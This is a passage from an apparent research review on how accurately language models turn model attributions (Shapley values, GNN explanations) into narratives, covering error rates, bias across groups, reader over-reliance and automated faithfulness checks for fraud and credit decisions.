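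Small error rates per factor add up over a whole narrative. In another set of 100 narratives, written by an older DeepSeek model, sign accuracy was 95.8%, rank accuracy 90% and value accuracy 99%, but 31 narratives contained at least one error. He and Martens chose this set, the worst of four, to leave room for improvement, so 31% is a pessimistic figure for that model.

Some of these errors come from a single phrase. One narrative listed four factors in the right order but introduced the last with "most critically", which made it sound like one of the main reasons. Other narratives describe one factor's effect as "slight" and the next as "minor", so a reader can't tell which is larger.

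Longer explanations are harder to get right. When He and Martens doubled the number of factors from four to eight, rank accuracy in the older DeepSeek model's narratives fell from 85–91% to 66–78%, depending on which model extracted the claims. Sign accuracy hardly changed. Explanations of graph models could have the same problem, because an explanatory subgraph can easily contain eight nodes, each with several features.

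Revising the text to make it flow better can also introduce errors. In one experiment, a language model suggested ways to make the narratives more coherent, such as grouping the favourable factors together. After two rounds of revision by Mistral Medium 3.1, rank accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, even though the system also checked the text for faithfulness.

Omissions need a different measure, since leaving out a minor factor is often reasonable. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, adds up the sizes of the Shapley values for the factors each narrative mentions. The narratives covered an average of 94.2% of the total. By this measure, phi-2's omission of the loan amount would lower coverage substantially, while leaving out age would barely change it.

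### Explaining bad news

The most detailed recent rates come from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) and concern people who received an unfavourable decision. The researchers used four public datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and American law students. For each dataset they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They then selected 100 people for whom the model had made an unfavourable prediction. In the experiment, people classed as likely to default were refused a loan, those likely to leave their job were denied a promotion, those likely to fail the school year were given compulsory remedial classes, and those likely to fail the bar exam had their law school application rejected.

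Five language models explained each decision to the person concerned in up to 250 words. They received the three largest Shapley values, the person's details and typical values for people who had been accepted. They also had to suggest what the person should do next. Grok 4.20, which wrote none of the explanations, extracted the claims from them. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

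| Language model | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large (2025) | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

If errors were independent, GPT-4o-mini's sign accuracy of 71% would mean that only 36% of its narratives had all three directions right, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o-mini's true share is probably higher because the errors cluster around certain features. Using it would still be too risky for a bank that sends thousands of these letters.

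In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a factor that had helped the applicant as a reason for turning her down. The two small models did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable factors, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Unfavourable decisions may be especially hard to explain faithfully. In the study by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, which covered a mixture of outcomes, the 2024 version of Mistral Large got at least 98% of directions right. On unfavourable decisions from two of the same datasets, the 2025 version got only 81% right for the German loans and 88% for the Portuguese students. This is a rough comparison, because the prompts and the selected cases were different. The lower figures are more relevant to fraud, where nearly all explanations are of unfavourable decisions.

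Van den Bulck and colleagues inspected the errors and found two main causes. In some cases, the language model follows its priors instead of the evidence. In others, it distorts the facts to justify the decision.

### Expectations that override the evidence

Some facts that sound bad count in a person's favour in the model. In the German data, these include having no checking account and having a credit history in the category "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described the effect of these values correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases.

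The clearest example comes from the Saudi employees, where the random forest always counted one to five years of work experience in an employee's favour. GPT-4o-mini described it as counting against the employee in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability and commitment. That assumption is reasonable for employees in general, but it does not describe how the random forest treated experience.

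Stronger models can make the same kind of mistake. In the experiment with reversed evidence, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told language models, in effect, that scoring goals had hurt a football team's chances of an award. If the models had reported the reversed evidence faithfully, only about 4% of the directions in their narratives would have matched the true ones. For some models, about 30% matched. In the examples about students, the models most often "corrected" the claim that having failed classes improves a student's chances.

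Here the correction happened to restore the truth, because the researchers had falsified the evidence. But a real model can learn something odd, and a compliance officer would want to know about it. If a fraud detector treated confirmed fraud reports as a sign of innocence, a language model that corrected this in its explanation would hide a serious fault.

A language model's expectations are also a poor substitute for evidence. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) had language models classify financial cases and compared them with boosted trees trained on the same kind of data. The two kinds of model agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50% to 60% of the time. The language models' stated reasons seemed to follow the features' names instead of the patterns in the data. The language models were explaining their own classifications, so this isn't an error rate for narratives,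 but it suggests that a narrator that falls back on its expectations will often be wrong.

### Facts bent to fit the decision

Sometimes the evidence contains no good reason for the decision. For a third of the Portuguese students, the three largest factors all pointed towards passing. The random forest still assigned them to remedial classes because, to get enough unfavourable decisions, the researchers had set the cutoff at a 10% risk of failing.

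Mistral Large and Ministral 14B described students' strengths as weaknesses. Some students who had never failed a class read that their record showed "challenges in the past". A faithful narrative would have to explain that the main factors were in the student's favour and that the cutoff was simply low.

GPT-4o-mini went further and changed the facts. For Saudi employees who had received outside job offers, it replaced the real value with the most common value among people who had been accepted. It then told these employees that they had had few offers, and suggested that this might reflect a lack of confidence in their current role.

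This also better explains phi-2's treatment of income. The low cutoff probably made the problem more common among the students than it would be in many real systems. But a bank that wants to miss as little fraud as possible may also set a low cutoff, and then some of the accounts it flags will have little evidence against them.

### Who gets the wrong explanation

Errors of this kind can affect some groups more than others, even when the language model treats everyone the same. Van den Bulck and colleagues investigated this for protected attributes such as sex, age, race and health. The random forests never used these attributes. One version of the language models' prompt included the person's real attributes, another left them out, and a third changed one of them, for example by relabelling a woman as a man.

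Each comparison isolates a possible cause. If two groups get different narratives even when the attributes are hidden, the difference must come from their other features. If relabelling the same person changes the narrative, the label caused the change. The researchers also compared each group's narratives with and without the attributes, and relabelled people with people who really had the attribute.

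The mistake about work experience is a general one, but it affected women and young employees more often. In the sample, 53% of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of men. GPT-4o-mini therefore got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. For employees aged 21 to 30 the figure was 34%, compared with 67% for older employees. Relabelling the young employees as older barely changed the figure, so the cause was their work experience, not their stated age.

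Distorting the facts had a similar effect. Students in poor health more often had three favourable factors, so the language models more often had to invent a reason for them. When the prompt omitted health, Ministral 14B got 56% of directions right for these students and 75% for healthier ones. Mistral Large got 83% and 92% right.

The study found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness between groups or versions of the prompt. None involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, which made too few errors for a pattern to show. Hiding the protected attributes didn't solve the problem for the weaker models and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o-mini's value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2% when the attributes were hidden, because it made up more facts.

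Some differences between groups remained with better models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no role in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. The assurance is true, but it takes up some of the narrative's 250 words. Non-white applicants' narratives covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt included race and gender, and 28% when it didn't.

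GPT-4.1 also wrote slightly less positive explanations for boys than for girls, and when girls were relabelled as boys, the tone of their explanations dropped to the same level as the boys'. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health to 28% of students in poor health, and in nearly half of those cases it wrote that health had affected the outcome. The prompt stated that the model being explained hadn't used health, so GPT-4o-mini invented this factor, mainly for students in poor health.

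Only the two strongest models tested, when not given the protected attributes, produced no significant differences between groups. Most groups had about 50 people, so the study could have missed small differences. It used a single English prompt and one narrative per case. Neither of those two models is among today's strongest, so the best available systems probably make fewer errors than the table shows. But a bank that can't send customer data to an outside company may have to run a small model on its own computers, and the small models had the worst results.

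### Misreading a graph written as text

A language model that narrates tabular data only has to read a list, but one that narrates a graph also has to work out which nodes are connected. The usual approach is to write the links out line by line. In an example from *Less is More* (2025), "0 -> 1, 2" means that node 0 links to nodes 1 and 2. To find every node that links to node 1, the language model has to search every line.

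Small models have difficulty with even basic questions about a graph in text form. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports GPT-4o-mini's answers to such questions.

| Question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Is there a link between these two nodes? | 87.0% |
| How many links does this node have? | 54.6% |
| Which nodes have links to this one? | 50.2% |
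| How many links are there in total? | 45.6% |
| How many triangles are there? | 14.4% |

Someone explaining account A would need the answer to the third question before writing about its neighbours. Language models can do this task well, since the best earlier text-only method scored 98% on it. A method that has the language model write a short program to find the answer scored 99.8% to 100% on the first three questions.

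The problem gets much worse as graphs get larger. In *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) tested models on 202 tasks with graphs of up to 10,000 nodes. The table shows the average share of fully correct answers across six model families, and the share for OpenAI's o4-mini.

| Nodes | Reading the text, average | Reading the text, o4-mini | Writing a program that loads a file, average |
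|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 83.5% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 38.8% | 57.6% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 34.4% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 20.2% | 46.3% |

Many of these tasks combine several graph problems, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model misread a link. The models also had to copy the graph out of the prompt so that a program could use it, which is closer to a pure test of reading, and they got it right only 54.5% of the time on average. Newer models would presumably do better, but the decline with size appears in every family that Wang and colleagues tested.

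Language models may also give too little weight to links they have read correctly. *When Structure Doesn't Help* (2025) compared prompts with and without information about the links in text-attributed graphs. The models tended to overlook the links, and the 13-billion-parameter model was no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. Both belong to the Llama 2 family from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* draws a similar conclusion from other studies, in which language models often relied on surface patterns in the text instead of tracking the structure.

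The risk of error in narratives depends on how much of the graph goes into the prompt. An explanatory subgraph with seven nodes is at the easy end of these tests. A customer's hundred closest contacts are harder to describe correctly, so it would be safer to have a program count and list the relevant links first.

### The missing rate for graph models

No published study appears to count how often narratives about GNN predictions reverse a direction, misstate a value or get the ranking wrong. The closest is Giorgi and colleagues' test of how well language models list a paper's neighbours. It measures misread links, but it used 2024 models and covered only counterfactuals. The basketball narrative left out the top-ranked feature, but one example isn't enough to estimate a rate.

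The tabular results carry over best when the evidence for a graph also gives a signed number for each factor. A strong language model given the four contributions to account A's score should make about as few errors as it does with four facts about a loan. Sign accuracy does not apply to GNNExplainer's scores, which are unsigned.

Account D would make a good test because its link to A lowers the fraud probability. If small language models made the same mistake with D as they did with favourable facts about loan applicants and students, they would present D as a reason for the flag more than half the time. Researchers could check this by removing neighbours one at a time for a few hundred GNN predictions, giving the signed changes to several language models, and counting how often the models reverse the direction of an effect.

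## Can readers tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one?

Most readers probably don't notice errors in a narrative, and unnoticed errors do more damage. In the available experiments, people with technical training caught some errors when they could see the evidence, while members of the public didn't clearly rate the same texts lower. Narratives do make technical evidence much easier to follow. No published experiment appears to have shown people correct and incorrect narratives about a GNN's decision, so most of the results below come from studies of tables, images and news headlines.

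### What people say about the narratives

Cedro and Martens ran the main survey on graphs. Fifteen of their 20 participants were academic machine-learning researchers and five worked in industry. Each participant saw three explanations from the basketball dataset and three from the film dataset. Each set of three had the same formats: GNNExplainer's output, a narrative, and a combination of the two. Participants rated how far they agreed with eight statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). An asterisk marks a statistically significant gain over GNNExplainer's output alone.

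| Statement | GNNExplainer | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation is understandable | 3.3 | 4.3* | 4.4* |
| I am satisfied with its clarity and thoroughness | 3.0 | 3.8* | 4.0* |
| It is convincing | 3.2 | 3.8* | 4.1* |
| It is suitable for telling others about the prediction | 2.8 | 3.8* | 4.2* |
| It gave me insight into the factors | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4* |
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2* |
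| I feel confident in the prediction | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9* |
| I am likely to use this method | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0* |

Of the 20 participants, 19 called the narratives a useful addition. The gain in trust from the narrative alone could be due to chance (p = 0.25), although a survey this small could easily miss a real gain of half a point. The survey included no lay users, who are supposed to benefit most.

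None of the eight statements tests whether the narrative is correct. Participants who saw both formats could have compared the text with the scores, but nobody asked them to.

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to turn Shapley values for tabular data into short stories, for example about why a model predicted that a student would fail mathematics. Members of the public who were surveyed found the stories convincing in 93.2% of cases. They saw the student's details but not the Shapley values, so they could not check the stories' claims about the model. Data scientists who saw the Shapley values found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases. The two groups differ in other ways, so access to the Shapley values may not explain the whole gap.

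A separate survey on images shows more directly that evidence about a classifier's behaviour makes little difference to how convincing readers find an explanation. Participants explained why a classifier had mislabelled a picture, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile, and then compared their explanation with one by GPT-4. When GPT-4 was told which part of the picture changed the classifier's answer when blurred (here, a cloud), participants found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time. When GPT-4 was told only what the picture showed and what the wrong label was, the figure was 66.8%.

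### Narratives help people read the numbers

Martens and colleagues also ran a test with right and wrong answers, which is the best evidence for narratives. They asked 68 people to imagine working at a bank and answer questions about a credit model's decisions, using either a narrative or a plot of the Shapley values.

| Task | Correct with a story | Correct with a plot |
|---|---|---|
| choose the best summary of the reason for a decision | 83.8% | 33.8% |
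| predict the effect of changing two features | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The last difference isn't significant, but the first is very large. Each question concerned a different applicant, so some plots may have been harder to read than others, though this is unlikely to explain a 50-point difference. People took about 11% longer with the stories. The result suggests that a customer or a new investigator would learn much more from a narrative about account A than from four unlabelled contributions.

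The benefit depends on the story being right, because people who can't read the plot have to rely on the text. In a sample story from Martens and colleagues, a rejected loan applicant lives in his own house, but according to the data he rents. The story also describes his savings of under 100 Deutschmarks as "significant".

Explanations can improve decisions as well as comprehension. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people classified images much more accurately when an AI's help came with explanations, especially when the AI's confidence was high. But the explanations also made people more likely to choose the AI's wrong answers, and several other experiments have found the same effect.

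### Agreeing with a model that is wrong

An investigator who reads a narrative has to decide whether the flag is right. Ideally, the narrative would make her more likely to agree with a correct flag and less likely to agree with a false alarm.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people, who judged whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time, and some also read its explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations didn't significantly change the accuracy of people's judgments. People who read neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw only the predictions, but much of the extra agreement seems to have been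 with wrong predictions.

The extremely persuasive texts, which contained exaggerated language, increased agreement less than the neutral ones. So telling a language model to write soberly won't prevent over-reliance, and a sober tone may even make the text credible. Because GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions, the experiment shows how people react to narratives but not whether they react differently to faithful ones.

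*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which the explanations did describe a separate model. The 306 participants assessed ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from that model, which was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. Another could also explore Shapley values, counterfactuals and other explanations on a dashboard. Two groups got the same material through a scripted chat, and one of these chats also referred to the participant's own reasons. The last group could question an agent built on GPT-4.

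| Explanation | Kept their own right answer when the advice was wrong | Switched to the advice when it was right and they were wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| scripted chat about the participant's reasons | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 agent | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more willing to accept advice. That helped when the advice was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the differences in overall accuracy weren't significant. The GPT-4 agent had the worst effect on people who started with the right answer, who kept it only 11% of the time when the model disagreed.

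Participants with the GPT-4 agent also had the weakest grasp of which features mattered. The researchers asked people for the three features that most influenced their decision and compared these with the Shapley values. This group matched poorly but agreed with the model on 89% of applications, so they seem to have accepted its conclusions without learning what drove them, rather than thinking independently. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. They added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study, so that group's results need repeating.

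### Doctors and true statements

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap marking the relevant part of the image, or with both. Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, not whether it was faithful to the AI.

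When the advice was wrong, participants who had only the text were 6 to 7 percentage points less accurate than those who had a heatmap, with or without text. The clinically accurate texts were the most harmful. Participants were about 10% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a written explanation that the radiologists had rated highly than when it came with no explanation.

An investigator who confirms the true facts in a case report on a false alarm may likewise become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

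In the same experiment, when good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, participants who had both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation. Kayser and colleagues think people combined the two sources to work out whether the AI was right. A fraud team could similarly show the subgraph beside the narrative, as in Cedro and Martens's combined format, though nobody has tested whether this helps investigators catch mistakes.

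Participants' preferences would have been a poor guide. They ranked the text-only version best on average and the heatmap-only version worst. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced the advice in both cases.

### How wrong an explanation has to be

Most of these experiments vary whether the advice is right, but Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how faithful the explanation was. They invented a classifier that sorted plots of a changing quantity into two classes according to one stretch of the curve. They had written the rule, so they knew which stretch mattered. The 200 participants saw heatmaps whose highlighting overlapped with that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds in which they saw the answers, participants predicted the classifier's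 decision in 20 new cases.

People who saw heatmaps with 70% or 55% overlap made worse predictions than people who saw perfect ones. Predictions were no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So faithfulness matters to readers, but small differences may not affect them. Even perfect explanations helped only some participants predict well above chance.

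The percentages don't translate directly into error rates for narratives, because a heatmap that is 15% off still highlights roughly the right place, while a narrative can reverse the direction of an effect and leave readers believing the opposite of the truth. Experiments have found that plainly wrong explanations harm people's performance. Baer and colleagues describe one in which misleading explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another, on architectural styles, people who had worked with wrong explanations also did worse afterwards without the AI.

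Baer and colleagues also found that participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they could predict the classifier's output only when the explanations were fully correct. With flawed explanations, a high rating was not a reliable sign that the participant understood the classifier. Surveys of readers' opinions, such as a bank asking customers whether its explanations are clear, are therefore least informative about the explanations that most need fixing.

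### What experts can catch

Experts notice some errors when they have the evidence. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, presented at a workshop in October 2025, Feustel, Rach and colleagues compared answers from fixed templates with answers from an OpenAI model. The questions were about credit and diabetes predictions. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated the answers from 1 to 5, using the underlying explanation as the standard for factual correctness.

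| Factual correctness | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| experts, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| experts, answers about Shapley values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| laypeople, all answers | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| laypeople, answers about Shapley values | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The language model had particular trouble with the Shapley values. The researchers had flipped the axis of a chart to make it easier for laypeople to read. Although the prompt explained the change, the model sometimes read the axis the usual way and got directions backwards. The experts marked these answers down heavily. Laypeople gave them slightly lower marks than the templates, which may mean some noticed a problem, but neither difference in their ratings is significant. Laypeople still preferred the language model's answers about Shapley values overall.

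The experts were less reliable than their averages suggest. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the three most consistent experts was only 0.02 for factual correctness, and 0.30 on the answers about Shapley values. The comparison also uses only five such answers, with four expert ratings of each. It is good evidence that experts as a group can detect reversed directions, but a bank shouldn't count on one reviewer to catch a particular error.

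The data scientists who read Martens and colleagues' stories were also wary of them. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". Only 38.9% said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the stories to make a general audience more confident, even though that audience is less likely to spot the assumptions.

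### What a customer can catch

A bank customer sees neither the graph nor the attributions, but she knows her own life and can catch mistakes that the bank's staff might miss. The loan applicant who supposedly lived in his own house would have spotted the error immediately. The owner of account A would notice if the narrative gave the wrong age for her account or named someone she had never paid.

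A reader might also notice reasoning that makes no sense. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 1,192 people true and false statements, half of them news headlines and half trivia. An AI labelled each statement true or false, sometimes wrongly. Some participants also saw a reason written by GPT-3. On a five-point scale, a wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.3. Explanations that didn't logically support the label raised belief in false headlines less.

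By this standard, a reader could reject the counterfactual explanation that a paper became "Case Based" because it was free of "Case Based" influence. But "A was flagged because it is a new account linked to D" has no such flaw. Its only error is in describing the model, so the customer can't detect it from logic or from what she knows about herself.

The same applies to most errors in language models' narratives. The customer has no reason to notice that B is missing, and if she reads that D raised her score, she can't know that D lowered it. Knowing more about banking might not help. Among people who read deceptive explanations, those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe it. Danry and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a reason, but they measured only how much people thought they knew.

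Readers may not become suspicious even when an explanation is visibly flawed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people saw correct decisions with faulty explanations. Most tried to reconcile the explanation with the decision instead of doubting the decision. If an explanation wrongly attributes an account freeze to the account's age, a customer with a right to contest the freeze could dispute the age and leave the real reason unchallenged.

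### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations often fail to improve decisions. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation helps only if the reader can use it to verify the answer. For example, checking a path drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one. If the AI draws the path, a person can accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, even if the AI makes more mistakes than she does.

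One paper lists 29 experiments and examines whether people with AI advice and explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 experiments they didn't, including one on fraud detection and one on lending that both used feature-importance scores. In three others they did, but people did equally well when the advice came with a confidence score and no explanation. The five clear successes involved mazes and factual questions, where the explanation let people check the answer.

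Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" when people judge individual cases with AI advice. This suggests that even a perfectly faithful narrative may not improve an investigator's decisions. Faithfulness can still matter to a compliance officer or a customer, who may need to know what the model used.

Fraud is harder to verify than a maze, but a narrative about account A can give an investigator something to check, such as whether B and C have an innocent reason for forwarding money so quickly. The customer can't check even that, because the bank won't show her other people's accounts.

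## How can the text be checked against the evidence behind it?

Readers miss many of the errors in a narrative, but a program can catch a lot of them by comparing each statement about the graph model with the explainer's output, which is still available after the language model finishes writing. If the two disagree, the program can block the text. The comparison is simple, but identifying the claims in the text is hard.

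### Three basic checks

After finding that phi-2 had explained a loan decision backwards, Pratama and Tseng proposed three checks on the finished text:

- membership: every factor in the text must be on the list of drivers that the language model received
- direction: if the text says a factor raised or lowered the risk, the factor's number must have the matching sign
- coverage: the text must name the driver with the largest effect.

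Phi-2's narrative fails all three checks. Pratama and Tseng say the checks need no human reviewer and no further calls to a language model. That is true of comparing the claims with the evidence, but a person or program must first identify the claims in the text.

They call the checks necessary but not sufficient. A text that names only the top driver, with the right sign, passes all of them. A bank could require more coverage by using *NEURON*'s measure, the share of the total attribution that the text mentions. For account A, a text that names B and C covers 3.4 of the 4.6 points, or 74%, while one that names only D covers 4%.

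For small language models, the direction check would probably catch the most errors. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' experiment on unfavourable decisions, Ministral 14B mentioned 94% of the three main factors but got only 76% of the directions right. GNNExplainer's scores are unsigned, so when they are the evidence, the safest rule is to reject any statement about direction.

### Checking numbers and order

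Value and rank checks make the same comparisons as the value and rank accuracy scores. Those scores depend on how researchers treat missing information.

Suppose a narrative discusses all four accounts but gives pass-through ratios only for B and C, and gets C's wrong. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues skip values that the text doesn't state, so its value accuracy is 1/2. The method of He and Martens counts unstated values as correct, which makes it 3/4. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' formula also skips any factor that isn't one of the model's inputs. A narrative that attributed the decision to the customer's nationality, which the fraud model never receives, would lose no points for it, so these scores can't replace a membership check.

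*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026), which comes from research on education data, applies a stricter rule. The baseline, the contributions in the text and a remainder must add up to the stated estimate. For account A, a text that cites B and C would have to satisfy

−3 + 1.8 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 1.6

where 1.2 is the remainder, from A's own ratio and D. If the text gave B's contribution as 2.8, the sum would come out wrong. Swapping B's and C's contributions would leave the total unchanged, so the rule also requires each factor to appear with its own value and signed contribution. Every other number in the text must be traceable to the same sum.

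### Turning prose into claims

The sentence "B and C, which forward most of what they receive, weighed heavily against A" names two factors and gives a direction for both, but it contains no exact value and doesn't rank the factors. A keyword search can't reliably identify all this.

The usual method is to extract the narrative's claims with a second call to a language model, as in Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues' work. This extraction model receives the narrative and a list of the predictor's inputs. For each factor in the narrative, it returns the rank, sign and value, leaving the value blank if the text doesn't give one. It never receives the Shapley values, so it can't copy the right answers.

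To test the method, the researchers shuffled the Shapley values among the factors before a language model wrote the narratives. The check flagged all 60 resulting narratives. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives written by people. Seven of those contained a mistake or an unclear statement, and one was a false alarm.

This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. Shuffling four values usually creates several errors, and the check only had to find one. The result doesn't show how often the check would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise correct text. Even for shuffled texts, catching 60 out of 60 is compatible with a miss rate of about 5%. When Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand, six contained an error: three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the main factors and one missed probability.

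Vague wording, such as "slight" for one effect and "minor" for the next, causes many of the false alarms. In the study by He and Martens, five language models extracted the claims and voted, which reduced these mistakes but didn't eliminate them. He and Martens examined 18 cases in which the vote was wrong. In ten of these cases two of the five models were right, in four only one was, and in the other four none was. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was right in 13 of the 18, so in those 13 cases voting gave a worse result than using that model alone.

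Rewriting the text can work better than adding voters. In one narrative, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the vague adverbs with phrases such as "the fourth factor", and the false alarm disappeared. The new wording is also clearer to customers.

Another risk is that the language model checks its own work. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which explains the inner workings of language models, one Qwen model writes the explanation, extracts its claims and judges the more abstract ones. A program checks the rest against the data. The paper acknowledges the circularity and limits it with hard-coded rules and settings that remove randomness. The rules should help, but removing randomness only makes the model's misreadings consistent. Using an extraction model from another company, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did, is a better safeguard.

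Some claims cannot be checked against the evidence. An extraction model can pick out the statement "criminals often move money on within a day", but no list of contributions can confirm or refute it. A strict system would have to delete such statements or label them as background.

### Calculating first and writing second

The language model can also submit its claims in a checkable form along with the prose. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, and also had a program do the calculations before the language model started writing.

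The predictor is a set of boosted trees that estimates a stock's return next month from tabular data on 30 characteristics, such as its price change over the past year. For each month, a program calculates each characteristic's share of the model's overall attribution by averaging the size of its Shapley values over all stocks and dividing by the total for all characteristics. The language model has to explain how these shares changed over six months.

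Before the language model writes anything, a program calculates the changes and trends and notes which characteristics overtook others. Each result goes into a register under its own identifier, such as "case_id#TMP:momentum12". The language model writes its text and a list of claims. Each claim consists of a subject, a predicate and a value, and cites the identifier of its evidence. A check based on fixed rules looks up the identifier and tests whether the claim matches the register.

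The researchers varied how much of the calculation the program did in advance. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Evidence in the prompt | Claims that match the register | Trends correct | Overtakings correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw monthly shares | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| plus calculated changes and trends | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| plus calculated overtakings | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

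Each calculation mainly fixed the kind of error it targeted. Spotting an overtaking only requires comparing two pairs of numbers, but the language model was unreliable at this until the program made the comparison. The same approach should work for a graph. For account A, the program could record that B contributed more than C and that together they contributed 74% of the points. The language model would then choose which facts to include and put them into words.

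The method needs a language model that can fill in the form. The program could read Llama 3.1 8B's output only 45% of the time, and the model's share of matching claims fell from 66% to 54% as the prompt grew. Even Qwen3-32B sometimes made claims without evidence. When the prompt contained no information about earlier months, it correctly abstained in only 84% of cases.

The rules also check only the list of claims, so they would miss prose that describes a share as falling when the attached claim records a rise. To look for such mismatches, Kim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the text of 400 narratives without the evidence and asked whether the main characteristic's share had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Its answers matched the register in 399 cases, so the prose was almost always right about the trend.

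Under the fixed rules, the same narratives had scored only 86%. On a second set of 400, which added comparisons with similar periods in the past, Claude's answers again matched in 399 cases, while the score under the rules was 74%. All 158 apparent failures across the two sets occurred because the language model had labelled its claim a "change" instead of a "trend", and the rule counted only trends. The small drop in the table, from 99.0% to 93.1%, may have the same explanation. Although fixed rules are predictable, someone still has to read a sample of what they reject.

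The narratives were also rather disjointed. Claude gave them about 4.9 out of 5 for staying within the evidence but only about 2 for combining it into an interpretation.

### Revising a rejected text

When a check fails, the system can send the text back to the language model with a note about the error. He and Martens tested this on their 100 narratives about tabular data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in 30 of them at first, in six after one revision, and in three after two revisions.

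Claude usually needed only a short note that named the factor and the kind of error, possibly because it could look up the right answer in the original prompt. But one narrative still had the wrong value for savings at the end, which He and Martens attribute to a note that flagged the error without giving the right value. Weaker models did better with exact instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 faulty narratives after two revisions with short notes, but only five when the notes explained how to fix each error. Most models stopped improving after the second revision, even when they were allowed nine.

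Exact instructions can also prevent a system from correcting an error. In the narrative that introduced its last factor with "most critically", the extraction model detected the wrong emphasis, but the feedback was to reorder the sentences and change nothing else. The sentences were already in the right order, so the writer left the text as it was.

The count of three remaining errors comes from the same extraction that guided the revisions. He and Martens read the narratives that were still flagged, and some were arguably faithful. They didn't read the ones that passed, because earlier tests had found no missed errors. So the true number could be lower or higher than three.

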